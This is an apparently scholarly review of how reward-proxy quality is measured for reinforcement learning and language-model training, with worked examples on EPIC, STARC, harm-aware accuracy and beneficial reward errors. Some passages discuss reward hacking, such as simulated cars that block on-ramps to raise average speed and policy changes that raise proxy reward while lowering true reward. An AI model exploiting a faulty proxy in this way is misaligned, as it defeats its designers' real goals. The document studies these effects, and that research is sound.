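Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used it in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) to evaluate EARS, a method for settings where trial runs are expensive or dangerous. Language models first propose a few measurable features of a task, such as the share of a population in critical condition during a pandemic. EARS then generates imaginary outcomes, collects preferences between them and fits a weight to each feature, all without running the environment.

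EARS was tested on simulators of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two different true rewards in each. A language model labelled the preferences, using a written description of the goal that a careful person could have produced. For the insulin reward that prioritizes the patient's health, EARS reached a coefficient of 0.85 (about 92% of pairs ordered correctly), compared with 0.27 (about 64%) when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The advantage was much smaller for the other insulin reward (0.89 against 0.79), and EARS did worse than direct prompting for one of the traffic rewards.

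Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the coefficient partly because training a policy in these simulators takes a lot of computation. They also argue that it tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, whereas a trained policy shows only the ones at the top of the ranking. The coefficient does test the whole ranking if the trajectories are varied enough. But they took their 500 test trajectories from policies at different stages of training on the true reward, and that training does not reinforce exploiting a faulty proxy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiments, cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps. If none of the 500 trajectories includes such behaviour, a reward that encourages it could still get a coefficient close to 1.

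## What the measures assume about errors, and the case for it

Shang and colleagues claim that the usual measures of proxy quality treat deviations from the true reward as strictly harmful. They say this about ranking accuracy in their abstract, add mean squared error in the introduction, and later extend the claim to EPIC, DARD and STARC. Taken literally, the claim means that every error lowers a proxy's score, which is false for most of these measures. On a weaker reading, it means that no error can raise a proxy's score above the true reward's, which is true of all five measures and of drop height.

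### Which errors lower the score

Mean squared error comes closest to assuming literally that errors only do harm. Any error on an answer the base policy sometimes gives adds to the total, and no other error can cancel it.

EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore some errors by design, so extra errors can improve a proxy's score. Suppose three equally weighted answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and a proxy overrates the first by 1 but gets the others right. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.16. If the proxy overrates the other two answers by 1 as well, all three rewards are wrong, but the distance falls to 0 because adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping, which EPIC ignores. The mean squared error, by contrast, rises from 0.33 to 1.

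An error lowers ranking accuracy only if it puts the tested answers in the wrong order, and it affects drop height only if it makes true reward fall as optimisation increases. About four in five of Karwowski and colleagues' results showed no such fall, so they got a perfect score on drop height.

Shang and colleagues could more easily defend the narrower claim that every error that changes the order of policies lowers the score. The table shows whether this claim holds for each measure, and whether a proxy can ever beat the true reward under that measure.

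| Measure | Errors it ignores | Does every error that reorders policies lower the score? | Can a proxy beat the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | None | Yes | No |
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scaling | Yes | No |
| DARD | Shaping, positive scaling, many errors on impossible transitions | Not proved | No |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling, $S'$-redistribution | Yes | No |
| Ranking accuracy | Any that keep the tested answers in order | No | No |
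| Drop height | Any that don't make true reward fall | No | No |

The entries for mean squared error and EPIC assume that the comparison covers every possible answer or transition. DARD's entry is uncertain because nobody has shown that two rewards with the same DARD form must rank policies the same way.

In their discussion of related work, Shang and colleagues accept that the research behind EPIC, DARD and STARC can be read as identifying deviations that are in some sense benign or beneficial. They object that this research disregards how deviations affect policy gradient training, where the order of policies isn't all that matters. For example, multiplying the true reward by 0.01 keeps all policies in the same order and gives an EPIC distance of 0, but plain gradient ascent with the same learning rate then takes 100 times as long. They also prove that some errors that change the order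 of policies do no harm in training, or even help.

### Why no proxy can beat the true reward

Under the distance measures, the true reward always has the best possible score and a proxy can at most tie with it, because a distance is never negative and the distance from anything to itself is zero. The same is true of mean squared error, because it is an average of squares.

If the labels come from the true reward, as in Shang and colleagues' definition, the true reward has a ranking accuracy of 100% and no proxy can score higher. With human labels, a proxy could score higher than the true reward by sharing the raters' mistakes, but this would be a fault in the test and wouldn't show that the proxy's errors were helpful.

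Regret can't be negative either, because it is measured from the best policy under the true reward:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ge 0\quad\text{because}\quad J(\pi^*)=\max_\pi J(\pi)$$

Worst-case regret covers every switch between policies that doesn't lower the return under the proxy. It is at least zero for any proxy, because switching from a policy to itself loses nothing. It is exactly zero when the proxy is the true reward, because then no such switch lowers the true return. Drop height is also at least zero, because the peak of a curve can't be lower than its end. It is exactly zero for the true reward, because optimising the true reward harder never lowers the true return.

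Gleave and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues set out to measure how different two rewards are. The true reward has the smallest distance because no reward is more similar to it than itself, so the measures don't depend on errors being harmful. The questionable assumption, that errors only do harm, comes in when someone uses the distance to predict which reward will train the best policy. In the Bouncing Balls experiment of Wulfe and colleagues, the true reward had a distance of 0 but produced the worst policy of the six rewards they tried.

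A measure can give credit for helpful errors if it compares a proxy with what training on the true reward achieves, which may be well short of the best policy. The normalised drop ratio of Wen and colleagues does this and can exceed 1. The rollout method can also favour a proxy over the true reward. By contrast, the harm-aware accuracy that Shang and colleagues propose gives the true reward 100%, so it can avoid penalising a proxy for a beneficial error but can't score the proxy above the true reward.

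### Two proxies for three answers

Suppose a language model can give a best answer, a decent answer or a bad answer to a prompt, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Shang and colleagues use these three values in a simulation. We compare two proxies:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy L | Proxy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Decent | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Proxy L gives the decent answer the same low reward as the bad one, like a checker that accepts only a perfect answer. Proxy S swaps the rewards of the top two answers. With a single prompt and all answers weighted equally, EPIC, DARD and the $L_2$ version of STARC reduce to the same Pearson distance, so they share a row below.

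| Measure | True reward | Proxy L | Proxy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, DARD and STARC distance | 0 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1.08 | 0.027 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Worst-case regret, as a share of the range | 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Drop height, as a share of the range | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| True reward after full optimisation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

S scores much better than L on the distances, the mean squared error and the worst-case regret. But a policy that fully optimises L always gives the best answer, while one that fully optimises S always gives the decent answer.

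L has a high worst-case regret because it gives the decent answer and the bad one the same reward, −1. Switching from always giving the decent answer to always giving the bad one therefore leaves the proxy reward unchanged but lowers the true reward from 0.8 to −1. That is a loss of 1.8 out of a range of 2, or 90%. For S, the worst switch is from the best answer to a mixture of 90% decent and 10% bad answers. Both policies earn a proxy reward of 0.8, but the true reward falls from 1 to 0.62, which is 19% of the range.

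Only S shows a Goodhart drop. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities for all answers and favours high-scoring ones more and more strongly, as in the maximal causal entropy method of Karwowski and colleagues. The true reward under S starts at 0.27 and peaks near 0.87, when the policy gives the decent answer 63% of the time and the best answer 36%. Further optimisation replaces best answers with decent ones until the true reward is 0.8. Under L, the true reward rises throughout, from 0.27 to 1.

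The two proxies have the same pairwise accuracy because each gets one of the three pairs wrong. L fails to rank the decent answer above the bad one, where the true gap is 1.8, and S reverses the top two, where the gap is only 0.2. Shang and colleagues also object that accuracy treats all incorrect rankings as equal. If the test instead has one example, with the best answer preferred and the other two rejected, L scores 100% and S scores 0%.

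### Why a bad score for L is reasonable

L works perfectly if the policy can give the best answer and training finds it. Suppose the best answer then becomes unavailable, perhaps because of a new length limit. A policy that optimises S gives the decent answer and earns 0.8. L scores the two remaining answers equally, so a policy that optimises L could pick one at random, earning −0.1 on average, or always give the bad answer. The proxy of Gleave and colleagues that ranks A, C, B fails in the same way once A is unavailable.

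This can matter even if the best answer hasn't disappeared, because best-of-n sampling can't pick it when the sample doesn't include it. If the base policy gives the three answers equally often and ties are broken at random, using L to pick the better of two samples earns an average true reward of 0.51, while using S earns 0.67. With four samples, L earns 0.78 and S earns 0.81. L earns more than S from five samples onwards.

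The crossover depends heavily on the base policy. If only 1% of its answers are of the best kind and the other two kinds split the rest equally, L doesn't overtake S until 170 samples per prompt. A researcher who publishes a reward model can't know which language model other people will use it with, or how many samples they will draw. For many of those people, S would be the better choice.

The maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues include a real example of rewards that worked for one policy and failed for others. AIRL, the method behind their two worst learned rewards, trains a policy alongside each reward. In the training maze, these policies earned returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did far worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the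 transitions the original policies made, but not for those the new policies made. Anyone judging the rewards by the original policies' returns would have approved both, even though their EPIC distances from the true reward were clearly high.

Reuse is another reason to want a distance that doesn't depend on one training run. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping learned rewards that are close to each other. If researchers study one reward in a group with interpretability methods, which examine the inside of a network, the regret bound gives some guarantee for the others too. A score that was good only for a particular policy and algorithm couldn't support this inference.

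Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that makes the case more general. If a proxy orders policies differently from the true reward, and neither reward rates all policies the same, then some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This also holds for L, where switching from always giving the decent answer to giving 1% best and 99% bad answers raises the proxy reward from −1 to −0.98 and lowers the true reward from 0.8 to −0.98.

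If a guarantee has to hold for every change of policy that the proxy approves, it can't excuse L. The switch from decent to bad answers loses 90% of the range, so any sound distance $d$, with its constant $U$, must satisfy

$$0.9\le U\,d(R,L),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d(R,L)\ge\frac{0.9}{U}$$

Even if most people who trained on L never had a problem, a distance of zero would give someone false assurance. So the high distance correctly reflects what could go wrong, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will do.

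### What the worst case has to cover

A guarantee can cover only some changes of policy. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, for example, is also based on the worst case, but only along one path of training and only for true rewards within a given angle of the proxy.

Under this rule, L would count as the safer proxy. Suppose training starts from equal probabilities and follows the path of steepest ascent. Optimising L moves the policy in a straight line to the best answer, and every true reward that correlates positively with L rises the whole way. The angle between L and the true reward is 55 degrees, so a developer who knew this would never need to stop early. With S the angle is 10 degrees, but the path turns when the bad answer's probability reaches zero. Under the rule, training stops there, at a true reward of 0.89, because continuing would lower the true reward to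 0.8.

So the two methods rank L and S in opposite orders, even though both are pessimistic. STARC allows for any pair of policies, including a switch from decent answers to bad ones that training on L gives no incentive for. The stopping rule covers only the next step of a known path. Its guarantee for L no longer holds if someone uses a different optimiser or removes the best answer.

Even with this narrower worst case, caution can mean giving up large gains. Karwowski and colleagues note that if training continued past the stopping point, almost surely only one of the possible true rewards would decrease at first, while most of the others would rise. Their rule gives up all these likely gains to avoid one possible loss, which helps explain why it lost so much true return in their experiments.

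Covering more possibilities also makes a guarantee weaker. Skalse and colleagues describe distances similar to STARC that don't use the transition function, so researchers can compare rewards without knowing the environment. These distances have some guarantees, but weaker ones than STARC's.

Someone who releases a reward model for others to train on, or who expects the environment to change, therefore has good reason to treat L's error as serious. But if a developer about to train one language model with a known algorithm does the same, they could reject the proxy that would have worked best.

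## Errors that cost nothing and errors that speed up training

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg judged a reward by how well a learner that used it did on the designer's objective. A learner with limited time, memory or foresight can do better on that objective with a reward that differs from it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied this idea in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), with an algorithm that keeps adjusting an agent's reward while the agent acts, to improve its performance on the designer's objective.

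Suppose a robot in a corridor is four steps from a goal worth 1 and can plan only one step ahead. Under the true reward, a step forward and a step back both earn 0, which gives the robot no basis for choosing between them. With $\gamma=0.9$, the designer can shape the reward with a potential equal to the best return available from each place, which is 0.729 where the robot stands, 0.81 one step closer and 0.656 one step further away. A step forward now earns $0.9(0.81)-0.729=0$ and a step back earns $0.9(0.656)-0.729=-0.14$, so the robot walks to the goal.

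The STARC distance between the shaped reward and the true reward is zero, even though the shaped reward is ideal for this robot and the true reward is useless to it. In Wulfe and colleagues' Bouncing Balls experiment, a shaped copy of the true reward also produced a better policy than the true reward did.

A language model that answers in one step can't benefit in this way, because shaping only adds a constant to the rewards for each prompt, and the constant cancels out of the policy gradient. An error that speeds up training in this setting must therefore either rescale the reward or change how the reward ranks policies. Shang and colleagues work out when an error that changes the ranking helps.

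### Which answers gain probability

Their model has one prompt, a finite list of answers and a linear softmax policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{\phi(y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_z e^{\phi(z)\cdot\theta}}$$

Each answer $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$, and training changes only the parameters $\theta$. The exponent $\phi(y)\cdot\theta$ is the answer's logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward $\hat J$ in infinitely small steps.

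In the simplest case the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so reinforcing one answer has no direct effect on another answer's logit. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(y)\cdot\theta=\pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(\hat R(y)-\hat J\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage over the policy's current average. Multiplying this advantage by the answer's probability gives what we can call the answer's pull. The probability matters because the model learns from an answer only when it generates that answer.

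The three answers from the previous section have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70, the average true reward is −0.456. Proxy L gives the decent answer −1 instead of 0.8, so its average is −0.96.

| | Best | Decent | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Advantage under the true reward | 1.456 | 1.256 | −0.544 |
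| Pull under the true reward | 0.029 | 0.352 | −0.381 |
| Advantage under L | 1.96 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Pull under L | 0.039 | −0.011 | −0.028 |

Under the true reward, the decent answer's logit grows about 12 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives the decent answer 14 times as often. Under L, only the best answer's logit grows.

Solving the equations numerically shows what happens next. Shang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.1 in their simulations, so one unit of time equals ten training steps.

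| Time | True reward, trained on the true reward | Best answers | True reward, trained on L | Best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | 2% | −0.46 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1% | −0.33 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.6% | 0.96 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 99% |

A policy trained on L gives the best answer 90% of the time after about 23 units of training, while a policy trained on the true reward takes roughly 3,000. Since both reach that level, L's advantage is in speed and not in the final result. For anyone with a fixed amount of training, though, the speed of learning determines the final result. L is also worse at first, so the true reward is the better choice for someone limited to 15 units.

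### A stall without an upper limit

Training on the true reward is slow because the policy first moves to the decent answer, while the best answer's share falls from 2% to about 0.2%. By then the policy nearly always gives the decent answer, so the average reward is close to 0.8 and the decent answer's advantage is close to zero. The best answer still has an advantage of 0.2, but the policy hardly ever gives it, so it also contributes little to training updates.

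The main theorem of Shang and colleagues describes how this delay grows as the best answer's initial probability, $p$, shrinks. Under the true reward, the time to get within a given distance of the maximum grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$. If the proxy marks the decent answer down to the level of the bad ones, the time grows no faster than $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, and they call marking down the decent answer a beneficial error. The result requires the decent answer to be better than the initial average and more likely than the best one.

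In the example, reward variance under the true reward starts about nine times higher than under L and collapses only later, once the policy has settled on the decent answer. Low initial variance, which Razin and colleagues identified as a cause of slow training, therefore does not explain the slow training here.

Because the two exponents are close together and the theorem's constants are unfavourable, the theorem separates the two training times only in extreme cases. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target of 0.9, the guaranteed minimum time under the true reward exceeds the guaranteed maximum under the proxy only if $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The theorem also requires the bad answers to start with between 4% and 8% of the probability, so it doesn't cover the example above. It shows that the stall can be arbitrarily long, but it can't be used to estimate the length of a particular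 stall.

Shang and colleagues simulated training with five possible answers, where the decent one started at a probability of 50% and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. Training on the true reward stalled at the decent answer in these runs too, and the stall lasted longer when the best answer started out rarer. The pattern was similar when they replaced exact gradients with gradients estimated from sampled answers. In practice, sampling could make the stall worse, because once the best answer's probability has fallen to 0.2%, a batch of 96 answers has an 83% chance of missing it.

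### Errors that barely matter

An error usually does no harm if it gives an answer a proxy reward below the policy's initial average. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the average proxy reward, so an answer that starts below the average stays below it, and its own reward always pushes its probability down. Whether the proxy gives the bad answer −1 or −0.6 makes little difference to the direction of training. Shang and colleagues present this as an observation with exceptions. The error matters if the underrated answer is the best one, and an answer can still gain probability if its features are similar to those of high-scoring answers.

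Errors on very improbable answers are also benign, by the theorem mentioned in the section on average error. Suppose the proxy is wrong by at most $\Delta$ on a set of answers $Z$ and right on all others, and let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector. Up to time $T$, the policies trained on the two rewards never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any group of answers, provided that

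$$\pi_0(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

The proof first bounds how fast the probability of $Z$ can grow. An answer's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability, so while $Z$ stays improbable, the two rewards give almost the same gradient.

With $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit on $\pi_0(Z)$ is about one in two million for one unit of training and about $10^{-102}$ for the 23 units that L needed. The limit is much stricter than necessary. In that section's example of an overrated, worthless answer with a probability of one in a million, the answer would take over only after more than half a million units of time under training with exact gradients.

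### Errors that do harm

Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of harmful error. In the first, the familiar cause of reward hacking, the proxy rates a bad answer above the best one. In the second, the proxy gives a bad answer a middling reward. The proxy still ranks the best answer higher, but if the policy already produces the bad answer often, training can stall there.

The proof uses the same theorem with the two rewards swapped. Suppose the true rewards are now 1, −1 and −1, and the proxy gives the second answer a reward of 0.8. Training on this proxy takes roughly 3,000 units of time before the policy gives the best answer 90% of the time, compared with 23 for the true reward. For most of the training on the proxy, the policy gives a worthless answer about 99% of the time.

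Ranking accuracy does not detect this error. The proxy scores 100% on a test where the best answer is preferred and the other two are rejected. Optimising the proxy for long enough also leads to the right answer, so a measure based on fully optimised policies would not detect the error either.

L makes the opposite mistake about the same answer. Scoring a decent answer too low reduces true reward somewhat for the first 20 units, while scoring a bad answer too high wastes thousands of units. Mean squared error is the same for both mistakes.

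### Similar answers help each other

Real answers have features in common. A program with one bug is nearly the same text as the correct program, and training on one affects the other. The general formula for a logit adds up the pulls of all the answers, each multiplied by how similar its features are to those of $y$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(y)\cdot\theta=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,\bigl(\hat R(z)-\hat J\bigr)\;\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y)$$

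In the three-answer example, suppose the similarity between the best and decent answers is 0.5 and both feature vectors still have length 1. Under the true reward, the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.205 instead of 0.029, because half of the decent answer's pull is added to its own. If the similarity is −0.5, the logit falls at a rate of 0.147, because reinforcing the decent answer suppresses the best one.

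When the similarity is negative, Shang and colleagues prove a longer minimum delay than before, and the policy may never recover. From certain starting policies, it never earns more than the decent answer's reward, however long it trains on the true reward, even though some setting of the parameters gives the best answer almost all of the probability. In these cases, marking the decent answer down could improve the final result as well as the speed of training.

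When the similarity is positive and high enough, learning the decent answer helps the policy reach the best one. Training on the true reward then takes time proportional to at most $1/p$, with no long stall. Marking down the decent answer can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one, so this error is now harmful rather than beneficial. Similarly, a middling reward for a bad answer can become beneficial if that answer is very similar to the best one.

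The condition for this failure can hold only if the proxy rates the decent answer below the bad ones. If the proxy rates them equally, as L does, the required similarity would be larger than the lengths of the two feature vectors allow.

In a real language model the features also change during training, and what the model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. The theory leaves out both effects.

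### Partial credit

Designers face a version of this choice whenever a task has several requirements. Suppose an output has value only if it meets every requirement, so the true reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is then a reward error, because it gives a worthless output a reward between 0 and 1.

Shang and colleagues tested its effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added the same two instructions from the IFBench benchmark to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One such instruction is that the response must start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the output followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt.

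When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it followed the two instructions about equally often, either reward tended to work. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same pattern.

A possible explanation comes from the pull formula. Suppose the model follows the easy instruction half the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. Then 1% of outputs follow both, and 49% follow only the easy one. Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.26, and the outputs that follow only the easy instruction have about 16 times the total pull of those that follow both.

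However, all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs in the main experiment's setting. In the other half, the model learned neither instruction. If one output in 1,000 follows both instructions, a group of 96 samples has a 91% chance of containing no success. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it provides no training signal for GRPO.

The starting probabilities don't fully determine the outcome either. With some other pairs of instructions, where one was much easier than the other, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, and in some of those cases all-or-nothing reward failed. Similarity between outputs might explain these exceptions, but nobody has tested this. Shang and colleagues chose the pairs they report to represent the behaviours they saw, so the experiment doesn't show how common each behaviour is.

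Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where partial credit was essential. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in a language they had invented, based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. The model failed every problem in one family even with 128 attempts at each. They compared three ways of rewarding it:

- Reward only for passing every test gave the model nothing to learn from, and training went nowhere.
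- Reward for the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
- A warm-up on the share of tests passed, followed by reward only for passing them all, eventually worked. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose suddenly to almost 100%.

With partial credit alone, the model got stuck on partly correct programs, which agrees with Shang and colleagues. The warm-up worked because it raised the probability of a complete solution from practically zero to a level where sampling could find one. Sun and colleagues also report that a short warm-up made training faster and smoother when the initial success rate was low but not zero. That is harder to reconcile with the advice to reward only full correctness whenever the model has some chance of achieving it.

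The warm-up failed on a harder family of problems, where the share of tests passed rose a little but no program passed them all. Another experiment replaced the warm-up with practice on other problems. Practice on recognising colour patterns led to near mastery of the target family, which is also about patterns, but practice on similarly difficult problems that treat colours as binary digits did not. This fits the idea that partial success helps when it resembles the full solution, though the experiment did not measure similarity inside the model.

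The same reward for partly correct programs helped at the start of training but hindered it later. EPIC and STARC each assign this reward a single distance from the true reward, regardless of the stage of training.

### Imitating successful answers

A proxy can also beat the true reward under a different training method. In success conditioning, developers sample answers from a model, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) derives the exact improvement from one round. For a single prompt, let $Q(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ counts as a success. The influence $I$ is the variance of $Q$ over the model's answers, divided by the square of the mean of $Q$. If the imitation is perfect, one round multiplies the success rate by $1+I$.

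Now suppose developers select answers with a proxy definition of success, whose influence is $\hat I$, and write $\rho$ for the correlation between the two success probabilities over the model's answers. The formula for the true improvement is

$$\frac{\text{improvement using the proxy}}{\text{improvement using the true reward}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat I}{I}}$$

A proxy with a low correlation can therefore still perform better if it separates the answers sharply enough. L does so in the three-answer example when we rescale the true rewards to success probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 and L counts only the best answer as a success.

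| | True reward | Proxy L |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that count as successes | 27% | 2% |
| Influence | 2.3 | 49 |
| Correlation with true success | 1 | 0.25 |
| True success rate after one round | 91% | 100% |

L's correlation is only 0.25, but its influence is 21 times as high, so the improvement is 15% larger. With the true reward, the developers would need 46 rounds to reach 90% best answers, because each round raises the ratio of best to decent answers by only a ninth. That gap is large but smaller than the one under the policy gradient, so the benefit of an error depends on the algorithm as well as the starting policy.

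The table's results are for perfect imitation from unlimited data. With L, only one sample in 50 is a success, compared with more than one in four under the true reward, so a developer with a few dozen samples might have no successes to imitate.

Russo also shows that a proxy can help or hurt depending on its threshold. The example has 100 options, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. One option reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards tend to be close to 0 or 1. The proxy counts any reward above the threshold as a success. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%, so imitating successes works better than it would with the true rewards. At 0.99, the good option succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical other option about 6%. The correlation is then negative, and imitating successes makes the policy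 worse.

### Gains from random rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues were the first to show, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate at mathematics even when the training rewards are random or incorrect.

The theory of Shang and colleagues gives no reason to expect a gain from these errors. If the reward is a coin flip, every answer has the same expected reward, so all advantages and the exact gradient are zero. If the reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, the exact gradient is the reverse of the correct one, and accuracy should fall. Any improvement must come from something the theory leaves out.

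Later papers disagree about why wrong or random rewards can improve a model's scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a coin-flip reward, an inverted reward, and a reward for matching the model's most common wrong answer. Its subtitle attributes the results to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead points to clipping, a limit that GRPO and PPO place on how far one update can change the policy. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The paper treats its training data as uncontaminated because none of the datasets it used appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math.

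Under either explanation, the gains come from what the model had memorised or from a side effect of the algorithm. L speeds up training because its error steers the policy away from a particular answer, which a coin-flip reward can't do.

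## Harm-aware accuracy: a measure that forgives some errors

Plain ranking accuracy gives proxies L and S the same 67%, although L speeds up training and S teaches the policy to prefer the decent answer to the best one. To separate such cases, Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware ranking accuracy (HAcc), which stops counting some wrong rankings as mistakes:

$$\text{HAcc}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-_1,\dots,\,y^-_K)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb 1\Bigl[\max_k \hat R(x,y^-_k)<\max\bigl\{\hat R(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

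Here $\bar V(x)$ estimates the policy's average proxy reward on the prompt before training. Without this term, the formula is plain accuracy. A proxy passes a test example if it scores the preferred answer above every rejected one, or if it scores every rejected answer below the policy's average.

The second way of passing comes from the theory of benign errors. If the proxy scores a rejected answer above the preferred one but below the average, training will usually make both less likely, so their order hardly matters. The mistake may even help if the preferred answer is only decent and a better one exists. But it does harm if the preferred answer is the best one the policy can give. The formula can't detect this case because preference data only rank the answers in the test set.

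### Applying it to L and S

With the same starting probabilities as before, 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70, the average proxy rewards are

$$\bar V_L=0.02(1)+0.28(-1)+0.70(-1)=-0.96$$

$$\bar V_S=0.02(0.8)+0.28(1)+0.70(-1)=-0.404$$

L ranks the best answer above the other two, but it gives the decent and bad answers −1 each. Plain accuracy counts this tie as a mistake, but HAcc does not, because −1 is below −0.96, so L scores 3 out of 3. S wrongly ranks the decent answer, at 1, above the best answer, at 0.8. HAcc counts this mistake because 1 is above −0.404, so S scores 2 out of 3.

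L passes only narrowly. Shang and colleagues estimate the average from 10 sampled answers, and the best answer is missing from 82% of such samples. The estimate is then exactly −1, so the bad answer is no longer below it and L's score drops back to 2 out of 3. But with an exact average, L gets full marks for any policy that ever gives the best answer, even if the policy does so too rarely for training to find that answer.

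### Weighting by probability

Errors on improbable answers are also benign, so Shang and colleagues test weighted versions of both measures, Acc-W and HAcc-W. Each example's weight is proportional to

$$\bar\pi(y^+\mid x)\prod_{k}\bar\pi(y^-_k\mid x),\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. If the three answers are one token long, the pair of decent and bad answers gets 91% of the weight:

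| Measure | True reward | Proxy L | Proxy S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Acc-W | 100% | 9% | 97% |
| HAcc | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| HAcc-W | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Weighting barely penalizes S, because its mistake involves an answer that the policy rarely gives. This is more reasonable than it looks, since a policy trained on S ends up at the decent answer, where a policy trained on the true reward stalls for thousands of units of time.

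Shang and colleagues include the exponent $1/|y|$ for numerical stability and to avoid a bias against long answers, but it makes the weights a poor guide to probability for longer answers. Suppose two 300-token answers have typical per-token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. The second answer is about 50 trillion times less likely than the first, yet its factor in the weight is only 10% smaller.

### Thirteen reward models and four language models

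To test the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and report similar results with GRPO. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, both to label the test pairs and to measure how much each language model had improved.

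HAcc took little extra computation. The test used 10 answers to each of 500 training prompts, or 5,000 samples per language model, and all 13 reward models could share them. By comparison, a single training run generated about 78,000 answers.

The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between each measure and the increase in true reward, calculated from the rounded results in the paper's appendix. The percentage in brackets is the regret (the paper's term), which is how far the increase from the reward model that scored highest on that measure fell short of the largest increase from any of the 13.

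| Measure | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | 0.13 (26%) | −0.12 (18%) | −0.21 (16%) | 0.34 (3%) |
| Acc-W | 0.10 (26%) | 0.02 (18%) | −0.07 (16%) | 0.29 (3%) |
| HAcc | 0.29 (0%) | about 0.4 (0%) | −0.19 (22%) | 0.34 (3%) |
| HAcc-W | 0.30 (0%) | 0.33 (0%) | 0.12 (16%) | 0.29 (3%) |

HAcc did better than plain accuracy on the two Llama models, about the same on Qwen, and no better on OLMo, where the reward model selected with it was worse. Shang and colleagues report that no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. Weighting helped in some cases and hurt in others. They conclude that improbable answers are not a main reason for plain accuracy's weak correlations, though the exponent in the weights makes this hard to judge.

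With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.56 before it is clearly different from zero, and none of these correlations is that large. The regret figures are even more fragile. Plain accuracy ranked the reward model OffsetBias above GRM by 7 examples out of 500. HAcc reversed that order by 2 examples for the larger Llama and by 4 for the smaller one, and this alone cut the regret to zero. For OLMo, HAcc reversed the order by a single example, and the regret rose from 16% to 22%. Picking one of the 13 at random would have given OLMo an average regret of about 14%.

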